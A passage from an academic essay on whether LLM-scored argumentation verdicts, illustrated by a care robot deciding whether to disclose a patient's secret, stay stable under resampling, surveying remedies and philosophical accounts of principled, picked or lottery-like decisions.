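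The experiment also needs a comparison with the same model answering each question directly 100 times, to show whether argumentation makes verdicts more or less steady. Finally, people would have to read a sample of the flips that came from new arguments and judge whether those arguments justified a different verdict.

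## Making verdicts steadier, and what that costs

If a test shows that a verdict flips too often, the designer can try to make it steadier. Most remedies require extra requests to the model or leave some cases undecided, and a few only hide the variation.

### Averaging repeated scores

The simplest remedy is to score each argument several times and use the average. If the errors are independent, averaging n scores divides the standard deviation of the error by √n. In the original care robot example, the danger argument leads by 0.10 and each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the verdict flips in 24% of runs. Averaging four scores per argument cuts the flip rate to about 8%, and averaging nine to about 2%.

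Averaging the scores works better than taking a majority vote over the verdicts. A vote among nine verdicts would still come out as "keep quiet" about 4% of the time, because it counts a narrow win the same as a clear one. Averaging also keeps a stray score of 1 from deciding a verdict by itself under DF-QuAD, since averaging it with lower scores gives a result below 1.

Close cases need many more scores, though. Six scores per argument bring the flip rate below 5% when the gap in average strength is 0.10, but a gap of 0.01 requires about 540. If two arguments are equally strong on average, the verdict is equally likely to go either way, however many scores the designer collects.

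Averaging also removes only errors that change from run to run. Suppose each wording of the prompt shifts each argument's score by its own fixed amount, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For about 8% of wordings, these shifts would exceed the danger argument's lead, and the robot would keep quiet no matter how many runs the designer averaged. Two designers who each picked a wording at random would reach opposite verdicts about 14% of the time.

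It therefore helps to spread the requests over several prompts. The table gives the flip rate when the scores contain both kinds of error.

| Scores per argument | All from one prompt | Each from a different prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 16% | 10% |
| 9 | 12% | 3% |
| No limit | 8% | 0% |

*The Coin Flip Judge?* provides some evidence that repeating a judgment does not remove such prompt effects. In a small test, two judge models answered ten questions 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts, and the wording changed the majority verdict for several questions.

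Averaging repeated scores helps little when the scores are already very similar. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, had models read 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their answers to maths problems. The models judged each student on two or three criteria, making 2,100 yes-or-no decisions in total. For four models, Frohn compared a single call with majority votes over three, five and seven calls at a temperature of 1. The repeated calls agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.886 and 0.969 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Majority voting raised agreement with human raters by at most 0.02 on a similar scale. The gain was not statistically significant, and seven calls cost seven times as much as one.

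Frohn's explanation is that each model scores consistently, whether right or wrong, so a vote can't correct a model that misreads a criterion the same way every time. This is a good reason to measure run noise before repeating calls. Averaging may still help with argument strengths, though, because the maths criteria came with detailed notes and examples of correct answers, and nothing comparable exists for the weight of a request for confidentiality. Frohn also measured accuracy rather than flips. If half of the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.886 would still mean that two calls disagreed on about 6% of all the criteria.

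### Fixing the seed or storing the first answer

A cheaper approach is to use the same scores every time. Some providers let a designer fix the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The same request then produces the same text, as long as the hardware computes the same probabilities. A system can also store its first set of scores and reuse them, as ArgEval does for its treatment guidelines.

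Either way, the measured flip rate falls to zero or close to it, but the verdict still depends on chance. In the robot's case, 24% of first scoring runs lead to the robot keeping quiet. If robots in 100 homes faced this case and each stored its own first scores, about 24 of them would keep quiet, and rerunning any of them would give the same verdict again. If all of them shared one stored set, there would be a 24% chance that all 100 kept quiet. A fixed seed is also fragile, because changing a comma in the prompt can change the sampled scores.

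Setting the temperature to zero has a similar effect. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated variation between repeated calls from variation between prompts. They asked Qwen3.6-27B to choose the better of two responses for 40 items, using 48 prompt wordings, both response orders and four calls per combination. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced their measure of disagreement between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006, but raised their measure of dependence on the prompt almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

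Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the model has a 60% chance of choosing the first response under one prompt and a 40% chance under another. The two prompts then produce similar mixtures of verdicts. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the first response under the first prompt and the other response under the second. Repeated calls with the same prompt now agree, so all the remaining variation is between prompts.

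The lower temperature made Qwen's verdicts steadier overall, raising agreement between calls with different prompts from 57% to 71%. But a designer who only repeated one prompt would miss the remaining 29% disagreement and conclude that nearly all the variation had disappeared.

A temperature of zero can also reduce accuracy. In Frohn's study, agreement between GPT-5.4 Nano and the human raters was 0.750 for a single call at a temperature of 1 and 0.564 at zero. The drop is surprising because the model's calls at a temperature of 1 agreed so well with each other, and the two largest models showed almost no difference between the settings. It is still a reason to check accuracy at both.

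Storing scores lets an auditor reproduce a decision and means that two patients in the same situation get the same treatment. But the designer should store an average over many runs and several prompts, along with the spread of the scores, instead of the first score the model returns.

### Scoring pairs of arguments instead of whole debates

Another approach is to ask the model smaller questions. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) argue that models disagree when they judge a whole debate at once, but agree much more on how strongly one argument attacks another. Their method, Gradual Ranking with Attacks and Support Propagation, therefore collects a score for every ordered pair of arguments and computes a ranking from the scores.

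Let Wᵢⱼ be the strength, from 0 to 1, with which argument i attacks argument j, and let Dₖⱼ be the extent to which argument k defends j. In the main experiments, D is the matrix product W × W, so k defends j by attacking j's attackers. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and each round replaces the strength sⱼ with

(1 − γ)sⱼ + γ × (1 + β Σₖ Dₖⱼsₖ) / (1 + α Σᵢ Wᵢⱼsᵢ).

Attackers increase the denominator and defenders increase the numerator. The constants α and β set how much attack and defence count, and γ sets how far each round moves a strength from its old value. The procedure stops when the strengths no longer change.

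Suppose "he is confused, so the request does not bind" attacks "he asked for confidentiality" with a strength of 0.9, and the request attacks "tell her" with a strength of 0.8. The argument about confusion then defends "tell her" with a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With the paper's settings of α = 1 and β = 0.6, the request settles at 1/1.9 = 0.53, and "tell her" settles at (1 + 0.6 × 0.72)/(1 + 0.8 × 0.53) ≈ 1.01. The argument about confusion stays at 1 because nothing attacks it. A well-defended argument can thus rank above an unattacked one, because the rule counts the defence twice, once by weakening the attacker and once by raising the numerator of the defended argument's score.

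Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths settle on a single result if

α ≤ 1/(4‖W‖₁) and β ≤ 1/(4‖D‖₁),

where ‖W‖₁ is the largest total attack on any one argument and ‖D‖₁ is the largest total defence. The proof covers strengths between 0 and 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments are far outside it. One argument in the paper has ten attackers with an average strength of 0.42, so the condition would require α to be about 0.06 or less. The procedure nevertheless converged on all of the small artificial graphs that Misra and colleagues tested.

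In the main experiment, five language models wrote arguments on 50 motions, such as whether to require warrants for police searches. In the pool setting, they wrote them independently, 40 for each motion. In the multi-turn setting, each of 250 debates had 20 arguments that responded to earlier ones. Six other models judged the arguments: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.2 Chat and MiMo V2 Flash. Each judge ranked the arguments directly from the text and also scored all pairs for GRASP. The table shows how well the judges' rankings agreed, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

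| Method | Pool | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.337 | 0.309 |
| Direct ranking, with GRASP's notion of strength explained | 0.393 | 0.064 |
| GRASP | 0.623 | 0.626 |
| GRASP, with all attack scores scaled down | 0.604 | 0.607 |

Agreement more than doubles in the multi-turn debates and rises by a factor of about 1.85 in the pool setting, although Misra and colleagues write that it more than doubles in both. The improvement in the pool setting is still large, since two judges put about 81% of the pairs in the same order, up from 67%.

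Much of the gain may come from averaging. In the pool setting, 39 attack scores directly affect each argument's strength, so a judge's random errors and its quirks about particular pairs largely cancel out. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Scaling down the attack scores makes the defence terms negligible, and arguments are then ranked almost exactly by total incoming attack, with a correlation of −1.000 in the pool and −0.998 in the debates. This variant still keeps over 90% of the gain in agreement, so adding up many pairwise scores is enough to get most of the benefit, and the more elaborate treatment of defence adds little.

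The experiment can't show whether pairwise questions are inherently better, because the two methods used very different amounts of computation. A pool of 40 arguments requires 1,560 pairwise scores, whereas a direct ranking takes one request. A fairer comparison would have each judge score every argument individually 39 times and average the results.

This distinction matters a great deal for a small framework. If the care robot has only two arguments that attack each other, there is one attack score in each direction and nothing to average. GRASP also produces a ranking rather than a yes or no, and Misra and colleagues measured agreement between models, not between repeated runs. Applying a cut-off to the pairwise scores could lose some of the benefit. In one debate, the strong attacks (those scored above 0.6) formed visibly different networks from judge to judge, although the judges' full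 sets of scores usually correlate well.

GRASP's rankings also do not track what people find convincing. In 5,717 online debates, voters found the side with the higher total strength more convincing 49.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. A small text classifier supplied the attack scores in this test, so better scores might have improved the result. Misra and colleagues conclude that GRASP measures how well an argument withstands the attacks in the network, which differs from persuasiveness. The distinction is reasonable, but a score that measured nothing useful would also perform at chance. Their best evidence that the pairwise scores are meaningful comes from 152 points and rebuttals written by people. Models gave the actual rebuttals an average attack score of 0.756, compared with 0.382 for other arguments.

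### Combining several models

Calling the same model repeatedly can't remove its biases. According to *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in how generously judge models score account for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark results when each answer gets a single score. Much of this difference may cancel out in an argumentation verdict. But a model can also consistently overrate one kind of argument, and detecting this requires comparing its scores with another model's.

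*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines arguments from several models before computing the verdict. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) each write up to three arguments for or against the claim. In the deeper variant, they do the same for each of those arguments. The system then joins the three trees at the root and either keeps all the arguments or merges those that a sentence-comparison model rates as similar enough.

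A separate model, GPT-4o mini, is then given each argument with the statement it bears on and picks one of seven labels, from "certain" (0.95) to "uncertain" (0.05), spaced 0.15 apart. The root claim either starts at 0.5 or gets one of five labels, from "true" (0.95) to "false" (0.05). The final two steps are the same as in the ArgLLM.

The table shows accuracy on 500 claims from each dataset. The version with a fixed root has one layer of arguments, and the version with a scored root has two.

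| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, root fixed at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, root scored by GPT-4o mini | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

With a fixed root, MArgE beats the majority vote on two of the three datasets, but it also uses GPT-4o mini, which the vote does not. Scoring the root instead of fixing it raises accuracy by about 13 points on average, far more than any other design choice. As with the ArgLLM, much of the accuracy therefore comes from the scorer's direct rating of the claim. Merging similar arguments lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on average.

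Ng and colleagues consider MArgE stable enough for uses that require reproducibility, because its accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points over three runs. But they didn't measure whether individual verdicts flipped, and accuracy can stay steady even when many do. Suppose 50 of the 500 verdicts change between two runs, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or introduce one. Accuracy would typically move by only about 1.4 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 point across runs. Most of the configurations show about that much variation, so the results are compatible with one verdict in ten flipping between runs.

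Combining models improves accuracy less than one might hope, because models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with labels from 100 people for each item. If k models have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

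independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that choosing different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

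A panel of models can become steadier without becoming much more accurate. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the policies that four judge models applied, without changing the policies' meaning, and recorded which verdicts flipped. For every pair of models, fewer than 20% of the items that flipped for either model flipped for both, so models seem to share their errors more than their flips. A majority vote flips only if enough members change their verdicts together, so it should flip less often than a single model.

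A steady combined verdict can also hide a disagreement between models. In the earlier example with two models and two prompts, the danger argument led by 0.10 on average with model A and trailed by 0.06 with model B. Averaged across both models, it leads by 0.02, so the robot tells the daughter. Enough runs would make this result repeatable, but replacing model A with another model like B would reverse it. The designer should keep each model's verdict next to the combined one.

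### Leaving close cases undecided

A system can decline to decide when the result is too close, instead of reducing the noise. Grounded semantics can do this when two arguments defeat each other. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces the idea to a rule Chow proposed in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Under this rule, the machine gives no answer when no option is probable enough.

For a gradual semantics, the designer can treat a band of final strengths around 0.5 as undecided. The next table shows the effect on the care robot under DF-QuAD, with the same noise as before.

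| Undecided band | "Tell her" | "Keep quiet" | Undecided | Two runs give opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 24% | 0% | 36% |
| 0.45–0.55 | 50% | 8% | 42% | 8% |
| 0.40–0.60 | 24% | 2% | 74% | 1% |
| 0.475–0.525, with nine scores averaged | 86% | under 0.1% | 14% | 0.1% |

A band wide enough to nearly eliminate opposite verdicts also eliminates most verdicts. Averaging the scores first makes a narrow band sufficient, which preserves far more verdicts.

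The band adds two edges at which noise can change the result. If "undecided" counts as a third verdict, two runs with the band from 0.45 to 0.55 differ 57% of the time, compared with 36% without the band. The benefit is that most of these differences are between a decision and "undecided".

The designer also has to set the band separately for each semantics. Under quadratic energy, the band from 0.45 to 0.55 would leave 95% of the robot's runs undecided.

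*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes the usual way to report on a system that can abstain, which is to give the share of cases it decides and its error rate on those cases. If the undecided cases go to someone else, the relevant error rate is that of the whole arrangement, including that person's mistakes. A nurse who gets 40% of the robot's cases and has no time to look into them may do little to lower that rate.

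*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) shows how often a cautious model can abstain when it should answer. The models had to pick the correct legal holding (the rule that a court's decision establishes) or answer that none of the options was correct. Jev, the decision model most cautious about wrong picks, abstained on 26.2% of the items that had a correct option and still picked a holding for 30.1% of the items that had none. Because decision models return probabilities, a user can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

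A designer can also accept a verdict only when all the models in a panel agree. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested this on predicting which of two versions of a web shop would do better in a trial. The panel was unanimous on 33 of 109 trials (30.3%), and 75.8% of those predictions were right. Always predicting a win for the second version would have been right on 93.9% of those 33 trials. The sample is small, but it shows that unanimous models can share a wrong assumption. Abstaining when models disagree removes many unstable verdicts but may leave shared errors in place.

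### Training for consistency

The remedies so far leave the model unchanged. Training it can also make its answers steadier, but De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that a model can become more consistent in its moral verdicts without judging any better.

The 156 dilemmas came from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program checked that no action could fulfil both of the conflicting duties in each dilemma. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments that won by the model's own judgement, and the steadier verdicts were a side effect.

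| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma flips when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Preference between two arguments flips when they change places | 29.9% | 38.5% |

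The trained model's verdicts flipped less than half as often when the options changed places, but it accepted the user's framing more often and understood fables slightly less well. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to rely on whatever premise is easiest to find, usually the one in the question. If the daughter asked the care robot, "As his next of kin I'm entitled to know, so is he taking his pills?", such a model might tell her every time without examining whether she is entitled to know.

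The last row matters most for an argumentation system because such a system uses the model to score arguments. The training that made the model's own verdicts steadier also made it less consistent when judging arguments written by others. A designer who wants steadier scores should therefore train and test the scorer on scoring. The trained scorer in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* varied less across paraphrases, but its training required claims with known answers.

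Examples in the prompt reduced flips even more than training did. With four suitable examples, the untrained model flipped on only 2.1% of the ambiguous dilemmas and sided with the narrator in 26.8% of cases. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its replies. It also labeled 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5.

All of these results come from one small model, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once. The measured rate of framing acceptance also depends heavily on which model judges the replies. The figures in the table come from the tested models' own assessments, while a larger model found framing acceptance in 54.3% of replies before training and 58.6% afterwards. Both measures changed in the same direction. Anyone who trains a model for consistency should also test it on questions where the answer ought to change, for instance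 by adding a false premise and then correcting it.

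## Can a verdict that flips under resampling be principled?

Averaging, abstention and training can lower a flip rate, but they rarely bring it to zero. Suppose the care robot tells the daughter the patient's secret, and the patient then learns that the same system, given the same facts, stays silent in 24% of runs. He could complain that the disclosure was bad luck. Whether this is a good complaint depends on what one expects of a principled decision.

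### Four meanings of "principled"

In the least demanding sense, a verdict is principled if the decider followed a stated rule. If the rule is "score the arguments, apply DF-QuAD and tell her if the root exceeds 0.5", every run follows it, so a flip doesn't violate it. But a robot that rolled a die and obeyed a published table would also be principled in this sense. A rule such as "act on the stronger reason" is stricter. If one reason is stronger, two opposite verdicts can't both follow this rule, so a flip shows that at least one run broke it. Users may well assume that the system follows this stricter rule, although designers usually publish the procedural one.

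People also call a decider principled for treating like cases alike. Resampling is a clean test of this because it compares a case with itself. At a flip rate of 24%, two patients in identical situations get opposite verdicts 36% of the time. But two people who draw straws also get different outcomes, and they are treated equally because they had the same chance. A verdict that flips can therefore still treat patients equally, as long as none of them face different odds for no good reason.

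In a more demanding sense, a verdict is principled if it depends only on the reasons that bear on the case and would change if they changed enough. A flip counts against the verdict in this sense if the reasons clearly favour one side. If they favour neither, a procedure that always gave the same answer would not follow them any more closely.

Finally, a principled decider can defend the decision to the person affected. The robot's arguments and scores explain why it told the daughter, but not why it told her instead of keeping quiet, if the same arguments led to silence in another run. A defence may still be possible, but it has to mention chance.

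### The case against

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks why a parliament divided over abortion shouldn't ban it for women born in even years and allow it for women born in odd ones. Each side would get part of what it wants, and opponents of a ban should prefer half a ban to a complete one. Yet most people find such "checkerboard" laws unacceptable. Dworkin's explanation is that a state should act towards everyone on one coherent set of principles, which he calls integrity. The abortion law would lack integrity because no plausible principle makes a woman's year of birth relevant.

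A hospital that used these robots would reveal some patients' secrets and keep others', and nothing about the patients would explain the difference. Nobody planned this compromise, but one authority acts through all the robots, so much of Dworkin's complaint still applies. But integrity doesn't require identical outcomes in everything. Dworkin accepts arbitrary lines in matters like zoning, and a policy of tossing a coin between equal claims could be a principle that applies to everyone. The objection is to differences that the hospital couldn't explain by any principle it would endorse.

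Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein object on more practical grounds in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical, and count it as error even if the judgments are right on average. If an insurer charges one customer too much and another too little, the mistakes don't cancel out. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' quotes for the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. On this view, a 24% flip rate means the robot is wrong at least 24% of the time, whichever verdict is right. This follows only if exactly one verdict is right, which defenders of harmless flips dispute.

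Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, propose a measure of arbitrariness for classifiers that make yes-or-no predictions about people. They train many classifiers on different samples of the same data. A case's self-consistency is the probability that two of these classifiers agree about it. If B classifiers split into B₀ and B₁, the estimate is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)),

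which is 1 for full agreement and about 0.5 for an even split. In one demonstration, 100 simple models predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend. All 100 agreed about one defendant and split evenly over another, whose prediction therefore depended entirely on which model was in use. With a more complex type of classifier, about half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5.

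Their remedy is to abstain when self-consistency falls below a threshold, set at 0.75 in their experiments. On a census dataset, the average error was close to 40% on cases where their simpler method abstained and 8% on those it decided. Many of the arbitrary predictions would therefore also have been wrong. A flip rate of 24% corresponds to a self-consistency of 1 − 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 ≈ 0.64, so the robot would have to abstain. The threshold corresponds to a flip rate of about 15%.

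Cooper and colleagues could calculate error rates because their datasets contain recorded outcomes, which a dispute about confidentiality lacks. They also found that arbitrariness can differ between groups. In the census data, predictions were less consistent for men than for women. Even someone who accepts lotteries should object if the robot's scores were noisier for patients whose files a translator had written, because those patients would face different odds for no good reason.

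An arbitrary decision may not always wrong someone. If a lender's software rejects a reliable borrower because of an accidental pattern in old data, the lender serves its own interests badly, but it has no general duty to pursue profit efficiently. The borrower could complain about racism or a broken promise, but neither complaint depends on the decision being arbitrary. If every lender uses the same software, however, the borrower loses access to credit altogether, and an accidental pattern can't justify so large a harm. On this argument, repeating an arbitrary rule everywhere is worse than varying it, and some randomness between lenders would at least spread the errors.

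The argument applies only partly to the care robot. A lender acts for itself, but the robot acts for a patient. It owes him a decision based on his claims to care and confidentiality, so he can object to even a single arbitrary verdict. The point about scale still applies, because if every clinic and pharmacy relied on the same stored scores, an error about this patient would affect him at all of them.

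### When reasons don't separate the options

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser defend some decisions made without a deciding reason. They say a person chooses when a preference for one option determines what they take, and picks when they have no such preference. A shopper who takes one of two identical cans is picking, and isn't being irrational. Sunstein adds in *Picking vs. Choosing* that it sometimes makes sense for government officials to pick too.

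*Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) distinguishes three situations in which the 1977 paper defends picking. The options may be equally good, like the cans. They may differ in ways the person can't detect, as with two identical doors, one of which hides a treasure. Or the person could compare them but reasonably decides the comparison isn't worth the effort, as when booking a hotel.

Two nearly equal scores don't show whether danger and confidentiality really balance, or whether one matters much more and the model can't detect the difference. They also don't show whether a quick check, such as finding out what the pills are, might settle the question. Picking is easy to defend if the reasons balance, and acceptable if nobody can find out more in time. It is hard to defend if the robot could have asked a nurse, because the effort saved is trivial compared with what is at stake for the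 patient.

High stakes don't entirely rule out picking. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit argues that standard decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make their biggest decisions without sufficient reasons, but denies that they have to. Unlike a person picking a career, the robot picks for someone else, the patient, who has to live with the result. For the robot, this difference matters more than the disagreement between Ullmann-Margalit and Ben-Menahem.

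*Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses "hard cases", in which there are reasons for each option but they don't determine which to choose. These may differ from exact ties. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that a small improvement to one option should settle an exact tie, but often doesn't settle a hard case. Someone torn between two careers usually remains torn if one offers slightly more pay. Numerical scores can't represent this, because any increase to one of two equal scores breaks the tie.

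A lottery is a more deliberate way to decide when the reasons don't settle the matter. John Broome argues in *Fairness* (1990) that if two people have equal claims to something they can't share, such as a kidney, a lottery is fairer than just giving it to one of them, because having an equal chance partly satisfies the loser's claim. If the claims are unequal, the person with the stronger claim might get better odds.

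A fair weighted lottery shouldn't have odds that depend on how precisely a model scores arguments. This makes it hard to defend the robot as a lottery that gives danger a 76% chance and confidentiality a 24% chance, because those odds don't come from the strengths of the claims alone. Averaging four scores per argument would cut the chance for confidentiality to 8%, although neither claim would have changed.

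### Reasons that permit and reasons that require

The philosopher Chris Tucker's theory of reasons explains how several options can be permissible without being equally good. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, turn it into a formal argumentation system. Each reason has two weights. Its justifying weight pushes an option towards being permissible, and its requiring weight pushes the alternative towards being impermissible. Option a is permissible compared with option b if

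total justifying weight for a ≥ total requiring weight for b.

An option is permissible overall if it passes this test against every alternative. The two weights can differ greatly. For example, avoiding severe burns can justify staying out of a burning building, but it doesn't require anyone to. That is why rescuing a child can be permissible without being a duty when the rescuer would be seriously harmed.

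Yu and colleagues apply the model to a simplified custody case with invented weights. The child's closer bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3. The better school district where the mother lives has a justifying weight of 6 and a requiring weight of 2. Both options are permissible because each one's justifying weight is at least the other's requiring weight (7 against 2 for the father, 6 against 3 for the mother). The judge still has to choose, so Yu and colleagues add a preference for the option that passes its test by more. The father passes by 5 and the mother by 3, so the father gets custody.

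If a language model had supplied these four weights, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the preferred parent would change in about 16% of runs. But both parents would remain permissible in about 98% of runs, and nearly all the flips would be between two permissible options. The judge could defend either result, although both parents should know how close the decision was.

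Noise can also change whether an option is permissible. When one parent asks for shared custody, Yu and colleagues add it as a third option. The father's justifying weight against shared custody is 5, and shared custody's requiring weight against him is 4, so he passes this test by only 1. With the same noise, he would fail it in 24% of runs. These flips are more serious because they change which decisions are acceptable, not just which acceptable decision the judge makes.

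A QBAF has only one base score per argument, which in Tucker's terms amounts to giving every reason equal justifying and requiring weight. With one argument for each option, both options are permissible only if the scores are exactly equal. Noise almost always breaks such a tie, so a dilemma in which either choice would be acceptable appears across resamples as a series of clear but conflicting verdicts. Asking the model for both weights would avoid this but would add more noisy numbers. An undecided band around 0.5 is a simpler approximation.

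### A hidden flip is not a lottery

Even if both options are permissible, nobody agreed to let an undisclosed flip choose between them. People who hold a fair lottery decide that the claims are equal, announce the draw and its odds, and use a device that nobody can influence. The robot's designer may have done none of this. The patient sees arguments and scores, so he assumes that the stronger argument won, when the result was partly luck.

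Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, names four ways to decide when reasons don't single out an option: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. Someone has to decide which of them suits the situation. With score noise, a random process determines the verdict by default, without anyone having decided that randomizing is suitable.

A clinic could partly answer the objection by telling patients in advance that the robot's reasons are sometimes nearly balanced and that chance then affects the outcome. But it should also ask whether chance is the best way to settle such cases. The robot can keep quiet today and tell the daughter tomorrow, but it can't make her forget what it told her. Unless the danger is urgent, this difference supports a public default of keeping quiet and asking the patient again, rather than leaving the outcome to chance.

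A defender of the robot can reply that human judges vary too. *Noise* describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. They all agreed on whether to impose a prison term in only three cases. If such variation doesn't make every sentence unprincipled, it seems unfair to hold a machine to a stricter standard.

This reply works against anyone who would replace the robot with a human decider without measuring how much that person varies, but it doesn't make the variation acceptable. Legal systems treat disparities between judges as a problem and try to limit them with sentencing guidelines, written reasons and appeals. A robot that varies as much as judges do needs similar safeguards. It is easier to supervise than a judge in one respect, because a designer can present the same case to it a hundred times with no memory of earlier runs, and failing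 to run this test is hard to excuse.

### Two verdicts with the same flip rate

Two versions of the robot's decision both use DF-QuAD semantics with the root fixed at 0.5. In the first, the danger argument is stronger than the confidentiality argument by only 0.02 on average, and each score varies by about 0.02 between runs. In the second, the verdict depends on how the clinic's software phrases the patient's file. The danger argument leads by 0.30 with 76% of the equivalent phrasings and trails by 0.30 with the other 24%. Repeated runs with the same phrasing give the same scores.

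| | Close reasons | Irrelevant phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate over equivalent phrasings | 24% | 24% |
| Flip rate when repeating one phrasing | 24% | 0% |
| Runs with a final strength between 0.45 and 0.55 | over 99% | 0% |
| Flip rate after a new fact adds 0.10 to the danger argument's lead | under 0.1% | 24% |

Cooper and colleagues' measure gives both versions a self-consistency of 0.64, because it depends only on how the results split. But the versions differ greatly in the other three rows, and these differences matter morally.

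When the reasons are close, confidentiality wins only by small amounts, with a lead below 0.05 in about 97% of the flipped runs. If the patient's condition turns out to be worse, the flips practically stop, so the system does respond to relevant facts. Identical patients also have the same odds of each verdict. If the two options really are that close, the clinic could defend either verdict, provided that it had disclosed the role of chance and couldn't easily have found out more.

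When phrasing causes the flips, the same new fact changes no verdicts, because confidentiality still leads by 0.20 in the files where it led by 0.30. Patients also face unequal odds, since one whose file contains "next of kin" might keep his secret every time while another whose file contains "daughter" loses it every time. No clinic could defend this to either of them. Both versions follow the published procedure on every run, so following the procedure does not by itself make a verdict defensible.

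An undecided band from 0.45 to 0.55 would send almost every run with close reasons to a human, but it would let through every verdict that depends on phrasing. Human review is right for the close case, but the designer also needs a test with reworded files to catch verdicts that depend on phrasing. Real systems will usually have both problems at once, since moral verdicts are known to be sensitive to rewording.

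Close scores are also weaker evidence of close reasons than assumed in this example, because a prompt that encourages moderate scores can lead a model to give very unequal reasons similar scores. The designer should therefore check whether other models and prompts also produce close scores, and whether people who know the patient consider the case close. If another competent scorer consistently puts danger ahead by 0.30, the near tie may come only from the first scorer's scale.

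Even an arbitrary verdict can have a flip rate of zero if the seed is fixed or the model has been trained to be consistent. A robot that always chose the first option listed, for example, would be perfectly repeatable. Cooper and colleagues likewise note that a process can be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong.

### Is there a stable ranking beneath the noise?

Calling the variation "noise" suggests that each argument has a true weight and that the model's score equals this weight plus a random error. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the argument with the greater weight wins more than half of the comparisons. The comparisons are then transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. A cycle, in which C usually beats A, would show that the scores don't come from fixed weights plus errors of this kind.

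Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such cycles. They used short descriptions of acts that each violate one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The models saw two descriptions at a time and answered "1" or "2" to indicate which was morally worse. They were shown all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

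The five models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without extended reasoning. The researchers read the probability that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first word instead of sampling answers repeatedly, so any cycles come from those probabilities and not from random word choice.

They tested each set in three ways. The weak utility model requires one ranking of the principles that the model's choices follow with a probability of at least 50% on every pair. The high certainty model raises this to 90%. The general random utility model allows several rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each choice. For any three principles, this requires

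P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1.

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| The other three combined | 17 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

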